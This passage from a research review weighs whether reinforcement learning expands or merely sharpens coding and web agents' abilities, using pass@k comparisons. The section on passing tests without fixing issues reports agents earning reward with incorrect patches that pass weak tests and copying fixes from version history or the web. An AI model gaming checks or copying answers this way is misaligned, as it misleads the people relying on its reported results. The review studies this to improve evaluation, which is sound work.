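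### Different instructions instead of training

Before training anything, Mohsin and colleagues ran the released Qwen3-Coder model eight times on each of the 500 issues, each time with an introduction to the task that described a different approach to solving problems. The model resolved 305 of the issues in at least one of its eight attempts.

Their other results show how large that number is. With the same prompt each time, the released model resolved 126 of the 270 test issues in eight attempts and about 113 of the 230 training issues, for a total of about 239. The fully trained agent resolved 164 test issues and about 146 training issues, for a total of about 310.

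| Model | Prompts | Issues resolved in eight attempts, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Same prompt each time | 239 |
| Released model | Eight different introductions | 305 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | Same prompt each time | 310 |

Changing the instructions therefore improved the released model's result almost as much as SFT and reinforcement learning did together, even though the trained agent had practised on 230 of these issues. The 305 and the 310 may not be mostly the same issues, and the trained agent might also do better with varied instructions. Still, the trained agent's pass@8 is weak evidence that training took it far beyond what the released model could do.

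The training data also support this. The SFT examples included attempts made with the eight introductions, so the model could learn to vary its approach without being told to. Variation matters because an agent gains little from trying again if it keeps editing the wrong file. Over eight attempts at an issue, the released model edited an average of 1.41 different places in the code, and the SFT model edited 1.98.

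The comparison also shows how much a base model's pass@k can depend on the prompt. Repeating one prompt measures how often the model solves an issue with its usual approach. If that approach rarely works, the model can look incapable of solving an issue that it could solve with another sentence in the prompt.

### Learning from issues that every attempt fails

Most of these projects remove issues that look unsolvable. In the second stage of their reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues dropped every issue that the agent had never resolved or had resolved more than two thirds of the time. Song and colleagues gave their teacher models three to 12 attempts at each issue and removed the issues with no successes or no failures. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning, this filtering raised the score from 54.2% to 57.8%.

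Some of the discarded issues have broken tests, so filtering them out avoids a lot of wasted computation. But filtering also discards hard issues that a model could sometimes solve, because a teacher with a 20% success rate on an issue fails three times in a row about half the time.

In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their agent hints so that it could still learn from such issues. When the agent failed one of the 817 training issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the error and the reference patch to write a short plan, a note on what to correct, and the location of the code to change. The agent then tried again with this hint. Da and colleagues trained the agent with DPO, which uses pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

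Hints raised the average number of successful training attempts from 138 to 165. At test time, the agent got no hints and scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.8% for an agent trained without hints and 9.4% for the original Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With 32 attempts, the two trained agents scored 38.4% and 34.2%, respectively. The gap between them grew from 2.6 points to 4.2 but stayed about the same in relative terms, at 13% and 12%.

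The hints seem to have helped the agent solve more issues, not just the same ones more reliably. But they came from a model that had seen the answer, and the training data also included some of Claude's attempts. Da and colleagues do not report the original model's score with 32 attempts, so the comparison cannot show whether either agent outperformed that model. Their agent also interacted little. It located the relevant code and wrote a patch without running tests to check its work.

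Partial credit can help without a teacher. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded their agent for the share of requested checks its work passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. In tasks based on existing code, any attempt that broke something that already worked earned zero.

Rewarding partial solutions can provide a learning signal even when every attempt in a group fails. If a task has 12 checks, an attempt that passes nine gets a higher reward than one that passes three, even if no attempt passes all 12. An agent could therefore gradually learn a solution it had never produced, as long as the partial solutions lead to it.

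Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on the DeepSWE benchmark, which involves adding new features to existing projects and is unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview agent. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 66 hard command-line tasks, the agent solved none before training and five after.

Each score comes from about one attempt per task, so the base model's score of zero is weak evidence that it could not do the Terminal-Bench tasks. Its average success rate could have been as high as 4.4%, and five gains with no losses would occur by chance about 6% of the time. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the base model usually came close, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model largely had the knowledge it needed and that training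 taught it to finish the work.

A much smaller model did not improve by the same pass/fail standard. Mohsin and colleagues gave their agents eight attempts at each of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The released model solved none, and neither did any of the trained versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the number of tasks on which the agent passed at least one of the required tests rose only from 17 to 21. Reinforcement learning had made this agent better at tasks it could already sometimes do, but the agent had no initial successes on DeepSWE to improve on.

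### Longer training and single-attempt scores

Many other projects report only how often one attempt succeeds. Golubev and colleagues report that DeepSWE-Preview rose from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and that the 14-billion-parameter SkyRL-Agent rose from 18.0% to 21.6%. Cui and colleagues raised a model from 53.6% to 58.2% with GRPO, and to 63.8% by also rewarding individual steps that exposed relevant files or made more tests pass. Their measure, Avg@4, is the average over four attempts rather than the best of them.

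All of those gains could be sharpening. Golubev and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-Preview's base model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and it resolved 44.0% of the issues in ten attempts. That is slightly more than DeepSWE-Preview resolves in one attempt, although the two groups used different setups. Single-attempt accuracy can also be a poor guide to how many issues a model can resolve with more attempts. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resolved 22.8% of issues in one attempt, compared with 39.0% for Golubev and colleagues' final agent, but both resolved 58.4% in ten.

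In an experiment explicitly aimed at sharpening, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 tasks it had solved at least once in four attempts, to check that their system was stable. After more than 200 passes, the model succeeded about 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning on a broader set of tasks raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter version from 56.2% to 65.7%.

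The smaller model's benchmark score peaked at 64.2% under one fixed set of sampling settings, then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 updates. To save compute, Liu and colleagues had been removing tasks once the model solved them on all eight attempts in a group. When they retested a sample of those tasks, the model's average score had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 in 150 updates, so it could still do the tasks but less reliably. The training reward did not reflect this decline because the model was no longer attempting those tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model barely declined.

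Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reports results from a much larger training run. It built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, with more pretraining on code and a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. Both the average score and the best score among K attempts rose during reinforcement learning. Cursor concludes that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only reweighting solutions it could already produce.

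The text gives neither K nor the scores, so this result is hard to weigh. If K is small, sharpening would make both curves rise. However, Cursor never trained on the same task twice, which makes a loss of rare solutions less likely. In the single-turn experiments by Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, pass@256 fell most during repeated passes through the same problems.

### Passing the tests without fixing the issue

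A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the tests and reference patches for 17,861 training tasks that had already passed the usual validation, and had it look for plausible but incorrect patches that would earn full reward. It found them for 5,351 tasks, or 30%. The researchers then strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other had not exceeded 55.5% after 350.

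Weak tests can inflate pass@k at large k, just as lucky guesses can in mathematics. A few tests written for one bug can be much easier to pass by accident than the full set for a programming puzzle, so code is not always as safe from false successes as the single-turn results suggested.

Agents can also look up the answer, because a project's version history may contain the later fix and an agent with internet access can download it. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. When both sources were available, it cheated in 19 attempts and resolved 39 issues, compared with 30 resolved when both were blocked. Reinforcement learning rewards a copied fix as much as an original one, so an agent trained with access to these sources could learn to copy fixes and then appear to solve issues that its base model never solved. Song and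 colleagues blocked the commands that display the version history, both when collecting examples and during reinforcement learning.

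## Web navigation and open-web search agents

Agents that work on websites or search the open internet can take dozens of actions per task, so if interaction lets reinforcement learning expand what a model can do, that expansion should be visible here. But most projects report only single-attempt success rates before and after training, which can't show whether the model learned to solve new tasks or just solves the same ones more reliably. Two of the projects below compare pass@k for the base and trained models, but they stop at five and three attempts, whereas the search agent on two-step HotpotQA questions had 64 attempts.

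### WebArena-Lite and BrowseComp

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum, a coding platform, a content management system (CMS) and a map. An agent might have to find a customer's orders or edit a profile, and a program checks the answer or the final state of the site. WebArena-Lite is a human-checked selection of 165 of these tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) explains that the full set contains many similar tasks. Some projects train on the other 647, so an agent may have practised something very close to a test task.

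BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short but hard to find. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent must name a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, was once helped by ascetics, and had a TV show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Searching for any one of these clues is not enough to identify the character. KARL's BrowseComp-Plus questions are similar but come with a fixed collection of documents.

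Several papers report single-attempt results. *WEBSERV* (2025) reports mean accuracy, which rose during reinforcement learning from 54.1% to 57.3% for one web agent and from 58.2% to 61.8% for another. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents on web pages generated by a language model and use success rate as their main measure. *DAGent* (2026) tests its search agent with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so hides anything the model does only occasionally.

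### Comparisons at five and three attempts

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a model that works from screenshots, before and after reinforcement learning on WebArena. With one attempt per task, the trained model's success rate was 8.1 percentage points higher than the base model's. With five attempts, the gap was 10.7 points, as the trained model solved 38.1% of tasks and the base model 27.4%.

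The widening lead is the opposite of the single-turn crossover, but as with the software engineering agents, sharpening could also produce it over so few attempts. A model that fails a task five times in a row could still plausibly have a success rate as high as 45% on that task.

Much of the lead comes from one website. The five-attempt score rose from 8.2% to 42.3% on map tasks, but by only 3.5 to 9.3 points on the other four sites. The base model's map score is oddly low. It solved about 30% of the tasks on every other site, and a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model in Guo and colleagues' comparison scored 28.5% on maps. The base model may have failed for a specific reason, such as not knowing how to operate the map or phrase an answer. If so, a sentence of advice in the prompt might have achieved part of the gain without training.

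The agent also trained on the test tasks, though without their answers. A second model, WebJudge, looked at the screenshots from each attempt and scored task completion from 1 to 5, along with the accuracy and efficiency of the actions. Steps that achieved nothing received a small penalty. Failed attempts could therefore earn different rewards, much like the partial credit for coding agents. This makes expansion more plausible than with pass/fail rewards, but because the agent practiced on the test tasks, the result doesn't show how well its skill carries over to new ones.

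Guo and colleagues also tested a different model on 87 live-website tasks it had not trained on. Its average score rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5. WebJudge produced these scores too, so the model may partly have learned what WebJudge scores highly.

*WebSailor-V2* (2025) claims expansion more explicitly. It trained a search agent with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and plotted pass@1 and pass@3 during training. Both rose on BrowseComp. On two easier benchmarks, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, pass@1 rose but pass@3 barely moved. The paper concludes that training expanded the agent's abilities on hard questions and made it more reliable on easy ones.

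Sharpening alone would produce the same pattern. If training doubles the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 20%, pass@3 rises from 27% to 49%. On an easy question, an increase from 80% to 90% raises pass@3 only from 99.2% to 99.9%, because it was already near its maximum. The developers note that three attempts may be too few to show the limits of the trained agent on hard questions.

They also found that the entropy of the agent's output stayed high throughout training, whereas it often falls sharply in training on mathematics. They attribute the difference to the unpredictable results that web tools return. An agent that keeps varying its approach should be less likely to lose rare solutions, but high entropy doesn't rule out such losses. Wang and colleagues found on grid games that an agent's reasoning can stay varied while depending less and less on the task.

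### The 71.6% record

Guo and colleagues are better known for their 71.6% success rate on WebArena, which put their system at the top of the leaderboard in January 2026. The system divides the work among four agents. A planner chooses the next step, a grounder turns it into a click or keystroke, a reflector checks what happened, and a summarizer writes the answer.

Three of the four agents use Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The fourth, the grounder, is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Guo and colleagues trained only with SFT. They also wrote tips for each website by hand. None of the four agents is the model they trained with reinforcement learning, so the record is not evidence about that training.

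Even when such a system includes an agent trained with reinforcement learning, the system's total score also depends on the other models, the prompts and how the work is divided. To isolate the effect of the training, a researcher would have to put the agent's earlier checkpoint in the same role and change nothing else, as Databricks did with KARL's summaries.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

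*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to navigate WebArena by reading the text of its pages. The models first imitated expert demonstrations, then practised on the 647 training tasks with a multi-turn version of GRPO and pass/fail rewards. To save space, the program replaced each old page in the agent's history with a short placeholder but kept all the agent's actions.

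The paper describes the demonstrations as 9,460 trajectories. A later paper on the same benchmark lists 1,122 trajectories with 9,460 steps in total, so 9,460 is probably the number of steps.

The table gives success rates on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Model and type of imitation | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B, standard | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
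| Qwen2.5, 3B, standard | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, with long reasoning | 6.1% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, none | 6.1% | – | slightly below 6.1% |

In the two standard runs, reinforcement learning increased the number of solved tasks by 40 and 23, which is too many to be due to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that trial and error let the agents find strategies that weren't in the demonstrations, but they do not report pass@k, so the gains could also come from sharpening. The Qwen agent's success rate on forum tasks fell from 42.1% to 26.3%, though this is a difference of only about three tasks.

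In the run without imitation, the starting model rarely succeeded. It often left out required parts of its commands, seldom earned a reward, and ended slightly worse than it began. Training can be expected to fail this way when every attempt in most groups fails, but the low average success rate does not fully explain the result. If the model had a 6.1% chance of solving each training task, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is plenty to learn from. Its successes were probably concentrated on a few easy tasks, leaving most groups with none.

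Other starting models have improved without imitation. Guo and colleagues skipped it in their WebArena run, where the base model was much stronger and failed attempts could earn partial rewards. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), also without imitation, reports gains from 10.0% to 18.0% and from 9.8% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These percentages imply a test set of about 50 tasks, so the gains are only about four and six tasks. Imitation is therefore not always necessary, but a model trained without it needs another way to earn its first rewards.

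The long-reasoning run suggests that the kind of imitation also matters. The agent trained on demonstrations with detailed reasoning performed better at the start of reinforcement learning than the agent trained on demonstrations without it, but worse at the end. Wei and colleagues suspect that the detailed demonstrations had taught it fixed patterns of thought that limited its exploration. This is weak evidence, because the final difference is six tasks between two single runs.

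Prompting alone also made a difference, as it did for the coding agents. When Wei and colleagues asked untrained models to write out their thinking before each action, the success rate rose from 3.2% to 6.1% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 15.9% to 36.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Both models also took at least twice as many actions.

### Saving progress between attempts

SCOPE, a method from Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, addresses the shortage of first successes directly. Ordinary training restarts the task after every failure, so the agent has to repeat everything it got right. SCOPE keeps the parts that worked:

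1. After a failed attempt, a helper model splits the record into subtasks and stores the successful ones as skills and the others as warnings.
2. The helper chooses a promising page that the agent has already reached, and the program replays the stored actions to get back there.
3. The agent sees a summary of what went wrong from that page before, chooses a different action, and carries on by itself. In another version, the helper chooses this one action.
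4. When an attempt succeeds, the whole chain of actions becomes a training example.

In one shopping task, the agent found the order page on its first attempt but then strayed to a contact form. On the next two attempts, it got stuck paging through the order list. On the fourth, it changed the view to show more orders per page but still didn't find what it needed. On the fifth, it repeated the route to the order page and the change of view, and completed the task.

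The potential saving is large. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row and the agent makes each with probability 0.6, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The agent would need about 165 attempts on average. If it could save its progress after each correct decision, it would need about 17. Feng and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for resuming from the wrong page. For a task of length L, the standard deviation of the number of attempts grows no faster than

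L^((1 + 2α)/2) / p

where p is the minimum chance of a correct decision and α is the number of constraints the task imposes. With restarts, it grows exponentially in L.

The same example shows why a first success under SCOPE doesn't necessarily mean the agent has gained a new ability. An agent with a 0.6% success rate fails 64 fresh attempts in a row about 68% of the time, so the task would usually look unsolvable even though the agent can already make every decision the task requires. SCOPE makes it practical to find these rare successes.

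The last step is supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories, not reinforcement learning of the GRPO kind. The natural comparison is with a model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on successes from ordinary restarts, using the same total number of attempts. WebVoyager uses live websites, and WebShop is a simulated shop.

| Benchmark and model | After imitation | Successes from restarts | SCOPE |
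|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Qwen2.5 3B | 20.2% | 36.5% | 40.2% |
| WebVoyager, Qwen2.5 3B | 24.1% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| WebVoyager, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 37.3% | 42.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 68.0% | 85.2% |

SCOPE's advantage over restarts on WebArena is only five tasks out of 134, but its WebShop results are well beyond chance. SCOPE also beat GRPO on WebShop, where GRPO reached 80.8% with the Qwen model and 76.2% with Llama. On WebArena, the Llama run started from a checkpoint that another team had already trained with reinforcement learning, and SCOPE raised the score from that method's published 45.8% to 54.3%.

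Feng and colleagues report that SCOPE's advantage was clearest on long tasks, both during exploration and in the final test. They define a task's length as the number of steps in any model's shortest successful attempt, and drop tasks that no model solved. This slightly favours the model that solves the most tasks. A long task that only SCOPE solved counts as a failure for every other model, while a long task that SCOPE failed is dropped unless another model solved it.

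The case study and the exploration results show that an agent can solve tasks it has already failed several times if it keeps its progress. They do not show whether the trained agent can then solve, unaided, test tasks that its starting checkpoint never solves. Feng and colleagues tested at temperature 0 and did not report pass@k for either model.

Some of the ability may also come from the helper model. In the main experiments, the helper was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model with access to information from the answer checker, such as the target page. Removing that information lowered the Llama agent's WebArena score by less than a point in the version where the helper chooses an action. Replacing DeepSeek with a specially trained 8-billion-parameter helper gave a similar improvement. The gains therefore do not seem to depend on DeepSeek or the checker's information, though the smaller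 helper had its own training data.

### More tool calls in one agent, fewer in another

Evaluations of search agents on BrowseComp also rely on single attempts. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025), *WebLeaper* (2025), *WebSailor-V2*, *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and Lu and colleagues report scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Source | BrowseComp after SFT | After reinforcement learning |
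|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| *Beyond Turn Limits* | 21.2% | 33.5% |
| *WebSailor-V2* | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| *WebLeaper* | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| Chu and colleagues | 39.4% | 42.1% |

Some researchers don't report pass@k and instead look at how the agent searches. Lu and colleagues found that their agent, DeepDive, made more tool calls as it improved, and concluded that reinforcement learning drives deeper search strategies. They built its training questions by taking random walks of five to nine steps through a database of linked facts and having a language model make the details vaguer. They kept only questions that GPT-4o, with basic search tools, failed four times.

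Their results on a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions separate the stages.

| Stage of DeepDive's training | Accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (QwQ-32B) | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| After SFT on trajectories from Claude | 7.5% | 32.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 9.2% | 33.2 |
| Or reinforcement learning on the blurred questions | 12.0% | 36.3 |

Nearly all of the increase in searching came from imitating Claude. Reinforcement learning on the blurred questions added fewer than four calls, and on HotpotQA it improved accuracy with almost no change in calls. Longer searches therefore cannot fully explain the gains.

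More calls are not always useful, either. When Lu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question and kept the answer that had taken the fewest calls, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 24.8%. Choosing the most common answer gave 18.8%. They think the agent stops early when it has good evidence and keeps going when it is unsure. They also penalised repeated, similar queries during training, which cut calls by about 14% and raised accuracy late in the run. But extra calls can serve a purpose. *WebSailor* (2025) found that on simple questions its agent, an earlier one, was often checking an answer against a second source.

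DeepDive's pass@8 on the same sample was 37.6%, three times its single-attempt accuracy. The paper doesn't report pass@8 for the SFT model. If that model also solved close to 37.6% of the sample within eight attempts, reinforcement learning would mostly have made the model more reliable.

During reinforcement learning, the average score of REDSearcher's search agent on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3, while its tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1 per question, so longer searches do not explain the improvement. Chu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to search more efficiently.

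Training may have done more than sharpen the agent. A better query could lead to an answer that the SFT model never reaches, and in fewer steps. But an agent that already finds the right page could also save calls just by stopping there, as KARL learned to do. Chu and colleagues had removed the hardest questions before training, so, as with KARL, any gain on never-solved questions would have had to come from practice on others.

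The two agents' results may not conflict on how much searching is useful, because DeepDive started reinforcement learning with about 33 calls per question and REDSearcher with about 101. DeepDive may have been searching too little and REDSearcher too much. Limits during training can also reduce the number of calls. Chu and colleagues trained a second agent, which handles images, with a limit of 20 turns, and they attribute its shorter searches afterwards to that limit. Its score rose on most benchmarks but fell from 25.3 to 23.5 on MM-BrowseComp, one of the hardest. That drop may be noise, but it is also what we would expect if the agent had learned to stop searching too soon.

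### The price of a pass@k curve

Pass@k data are scarce partly because collecting them takes so many tool calls. Giving one model 128 attempts at each BrowseComp question would mean about 162,000 attempts, or nearly 15 million tool calls at REDSearcher's 90 calls per attempt. Search results also change over time, so a fair test would have to run the base and trained models in the same period.

The test would take much less compute on WebArena-Lite. Making 128 attempts at each of its 165 tasks would require roughly 210,000 to 360,000 model calls, assuming the 10 to 17 actions per attempt that Wei and colleagues report for prompted models. Feng and colleagues estimate that a single GRPO training run on WebShop used about 242,000 calls. Real websites are slower than a simulated shop, and the evaluator has to reset them between attempts, but the groups that train these agents could make this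 many calls.

After reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues' Qwen agent solved at least 23 tasks that it had failed after imitation learning. A smaller but still useful test would run the imitation checkpoint another 128 times on 23 of these tasks. This would take fewer than 3,000 attempts and show how many of the tasks the checkpoint could already solve.

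## Why interaction might change the single-turn result

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, trained agents still outperformed their base models when both had many attempts, whereas trained single-turn models usually lost that lead. At least four explanations could account for the difference. Each attributes the base model's failures to a different cause, and so predicts that a different kind of help would let it catch up without reinforcement learning.

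| Explanation | Why the base model fails | What should help it catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | It often gets each step right, but rarely gets them all right in one attempt | Saving its progress between steps |
| Tools | It lacks information that only a tool can return | Access to the same tool |
| Composition | It has the separate skills but does not combine them | Splitting the task into parts that each need one skill |
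| Protocol | It could do the task but mishandles the interface, for example by never submitting an answer | A better prompt, a few examples, or light SFT on format |

### Small gains over many steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the attempt. A base model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in 0.5^20 of its attempts, or about one in a million. If training raises the rate to 80% per step, the trained agent succeeds about once in 87 attempts. With 128 attempts, the trained agent has a 77% chance of solving the task at least once, compared with 0.01% for the base model. The base model could solve the task in principle, but it would need about 730,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

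Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the length of task an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent's success rate falls to s at a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At a target success rate of 50%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can manage 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can manage 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the manageable task ten times as long.

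The same arithmetic means that the agent can't learn much from the 20-step task at first. With eight attempts per group and a 50% success rate per step, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. The agent would have to improve on shorter tasks that use the same kinds of steps. On a five-step task, about 22% of groups would contain a success at the same 50% rate. Once the agent reached 80% per step, about 9% of groups on the 20-step task would contain a success, and the agent could learn from that task directly.

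Errors also compound in long mathematical solutions, so compounding can explain the contrast with single-turn results only if the agent tasks have longer chains of steps that the base model often gets wrong. This is plausible because, in the main training experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model already solved 69% of the held-out mathematics problems within 256 attempts. Its chance of solving most of those problems on a given attempt was therefore far above one in a million.

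### Steps that depend on each other

The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. The answer can differ greatly if either assumption is changed.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts start with a good plan, after which each step succeeds 95% of the time, and half start with a bad plan, after which each step succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate on the first step is still 50%, but the agent completes the 20-step task in 18% of its attempts instead of one in a million. The base model would almost certainly solve this task within a few dozen attempts. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can therefore make a solvable task look impossible.

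Retries matter almost as much. If the agent notices each mistake and can try that step once more, a 50% success rate per try becomes 75% per step, and the agent completes the 20-step task once in 315 attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts, the base model would have a 96% chance of solving it at least once. Compounding should therefore widen the gap between trained and base models most on tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

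Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

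To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but past errors still lowered their accuracy. But when Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong.

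Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. Another possibility is that the models did not look back at their old answers, because the program removed earlier reasoning from the history. If the first suggestion is right, reinforcement learning could greatly improve an agent's success on long tasks without making it better at any step taken from a clean start. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that training improved the agent's next action mainly after a mistake.

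Evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. On this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. In the data Ord was trying to explain, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded that the risk probably falls as an agent gets further into a task.

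*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. The average risk can therefore appear to fall with length even if the risk within each task is constant.

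Running the same task twice helps show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If a task has a constant risk of failure λ per minute, two runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as one run of length 2t. So agents should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks about as often as they succeed once on two-hour tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the risk fell during a task, the single task with the same success rate would be longer than two hours. In Zhao's analysis of two data releases, the typical estimate of that length for the strongest models was about 1.3 hours in one and 1.4 in the other, which suggests that the risk rises.

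That could mean that errors build up faster than the simple formula implies, or just that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The result also depends on unverified assumptions about the data. In the newer release, the result was no longer clear for any of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. None of these analyses compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, but they give little reason to assume that the success rate per step is constant.

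### Whether compounding counts as expansion

If a trained agent solves a 20-step task that its base model solves once in a million attempts, the result would almost certainly count as expansion under the working definition, at any number of attempts used so far. With 1,024 attempts, for example, the base model would have only a 0.1% chance of solving the task. In principle, though, this is sharpening, because the base model would eventually solve the task given enough attempts.

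This can reasonably be called expansion at the stated number of attempts, since running a million long trajectories per task to find one success is impractical. Learning a step that the base model could not do is a different kind of expansion. A developer worried about what an agent will learn could predict the ability by testing the steps separately, even though sampling whole tasks would not reveal it.

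A task can have a one-in-a-million success rate because it has many moderately hard steps or because it has one nearly impossible step, and the two cases have different implications. An evaluator can tell them apart by having the base model continue a trained agent's successful trajectory from different points. If the task has 20 steps at 50% each, the base model should succeed about once in 1,000 attempts from the halfway point and once in 32 from five steps before the end. If one step is the obstacle, the base model's success rate should stay near zero when it starts before that step and jump when it starts after it.

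A related test is to save the base model's progress after each correct step, as SCOPE did for web agents. If compounding is the whole explanation, a base model that succeeds at each step half the time should finish the 20-step task after about 40 tries at individual steps. The evaluator has to recognise correct steps, and doing so can give the agent information, so the trained agent should get the same help.

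### Information the model could not generate

An agent can search the web or run a program and continue from a result that it could not have worked out itself. Lin and Xu prove that this lets a model reach solutions that are out of reach with text alone. Their theorem uses the empirical support, here the set of all responses, correct or not, whose probability is at least some threshold ε. For a suitable ε and set of problems,

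supp_ε(text only) ⊂ supp_ε(with tool)

so the model with the tool can produce every response that the text-only model can produce at that threshold, and at least one more.

The first half of the proof says that a model with a tool can always ignore it and write a text-only response. The second half uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns each input a random but fixed output, so that the only way to learn an output is to ask. Suppose that solving a problem requires an output of m bits. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, while a model without access has to guess it, so for the same solution y*,

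P_text(y*) = P_tool(y*) × 2^(−m)

If the output is 256 bits long, the text-only model's chance is smaller by a factor of about 10^77. Every correct answer to such a problem must contain the right output, so this limits the model's total success rate as well as the probability of one particular response.

The first half has a small gap because a model that can ignore its tool may still call it on some attempts, and on those attempts it does not write the text-only response. This can lower that response's probability from just above ε to below it. The oracle argument does not depend on this, and clearly shows that a tool can supply information that no realistic number of guesses would produce.

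Lin and Xu also prove a version for models that can use only a limited amount of text. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that checked them one by one in text would run out of space. They informally extend both arguments to search engines, external memory and interactive environments. A search result that contains an unfamiliar name is much like the oracle's output, because a model that has never seen the name would otherwise have to guess it.

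These results concern access to a tool, not training. The oracle proof compares the same language model with and without the tool. A base model gets the same advantage once it has the tool.

The logic of the support-preservation theorem still applies when a model uses a tool. If a base model with a search engine has zero probability of producing a trajectory, that trajectory will never appear among the model's own attempts during training.

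### A pass@k comparison with Python on one side

Lin and Xu's experiment varies both tool access and training. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems and let it run Python code as it worked. They compared its pass@k with that of a text-only model labelled "Qwen3-8B", apparently the model before this training. Each table cell gives the result for the trained model with Python first and the text-only model second.

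| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 90.2% / 83.1% | 96.7% / 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% / 51.8% | 91.2% / 76.1% | 96.7% / 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 51.3% / 35.9% | 72.3% / 55.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

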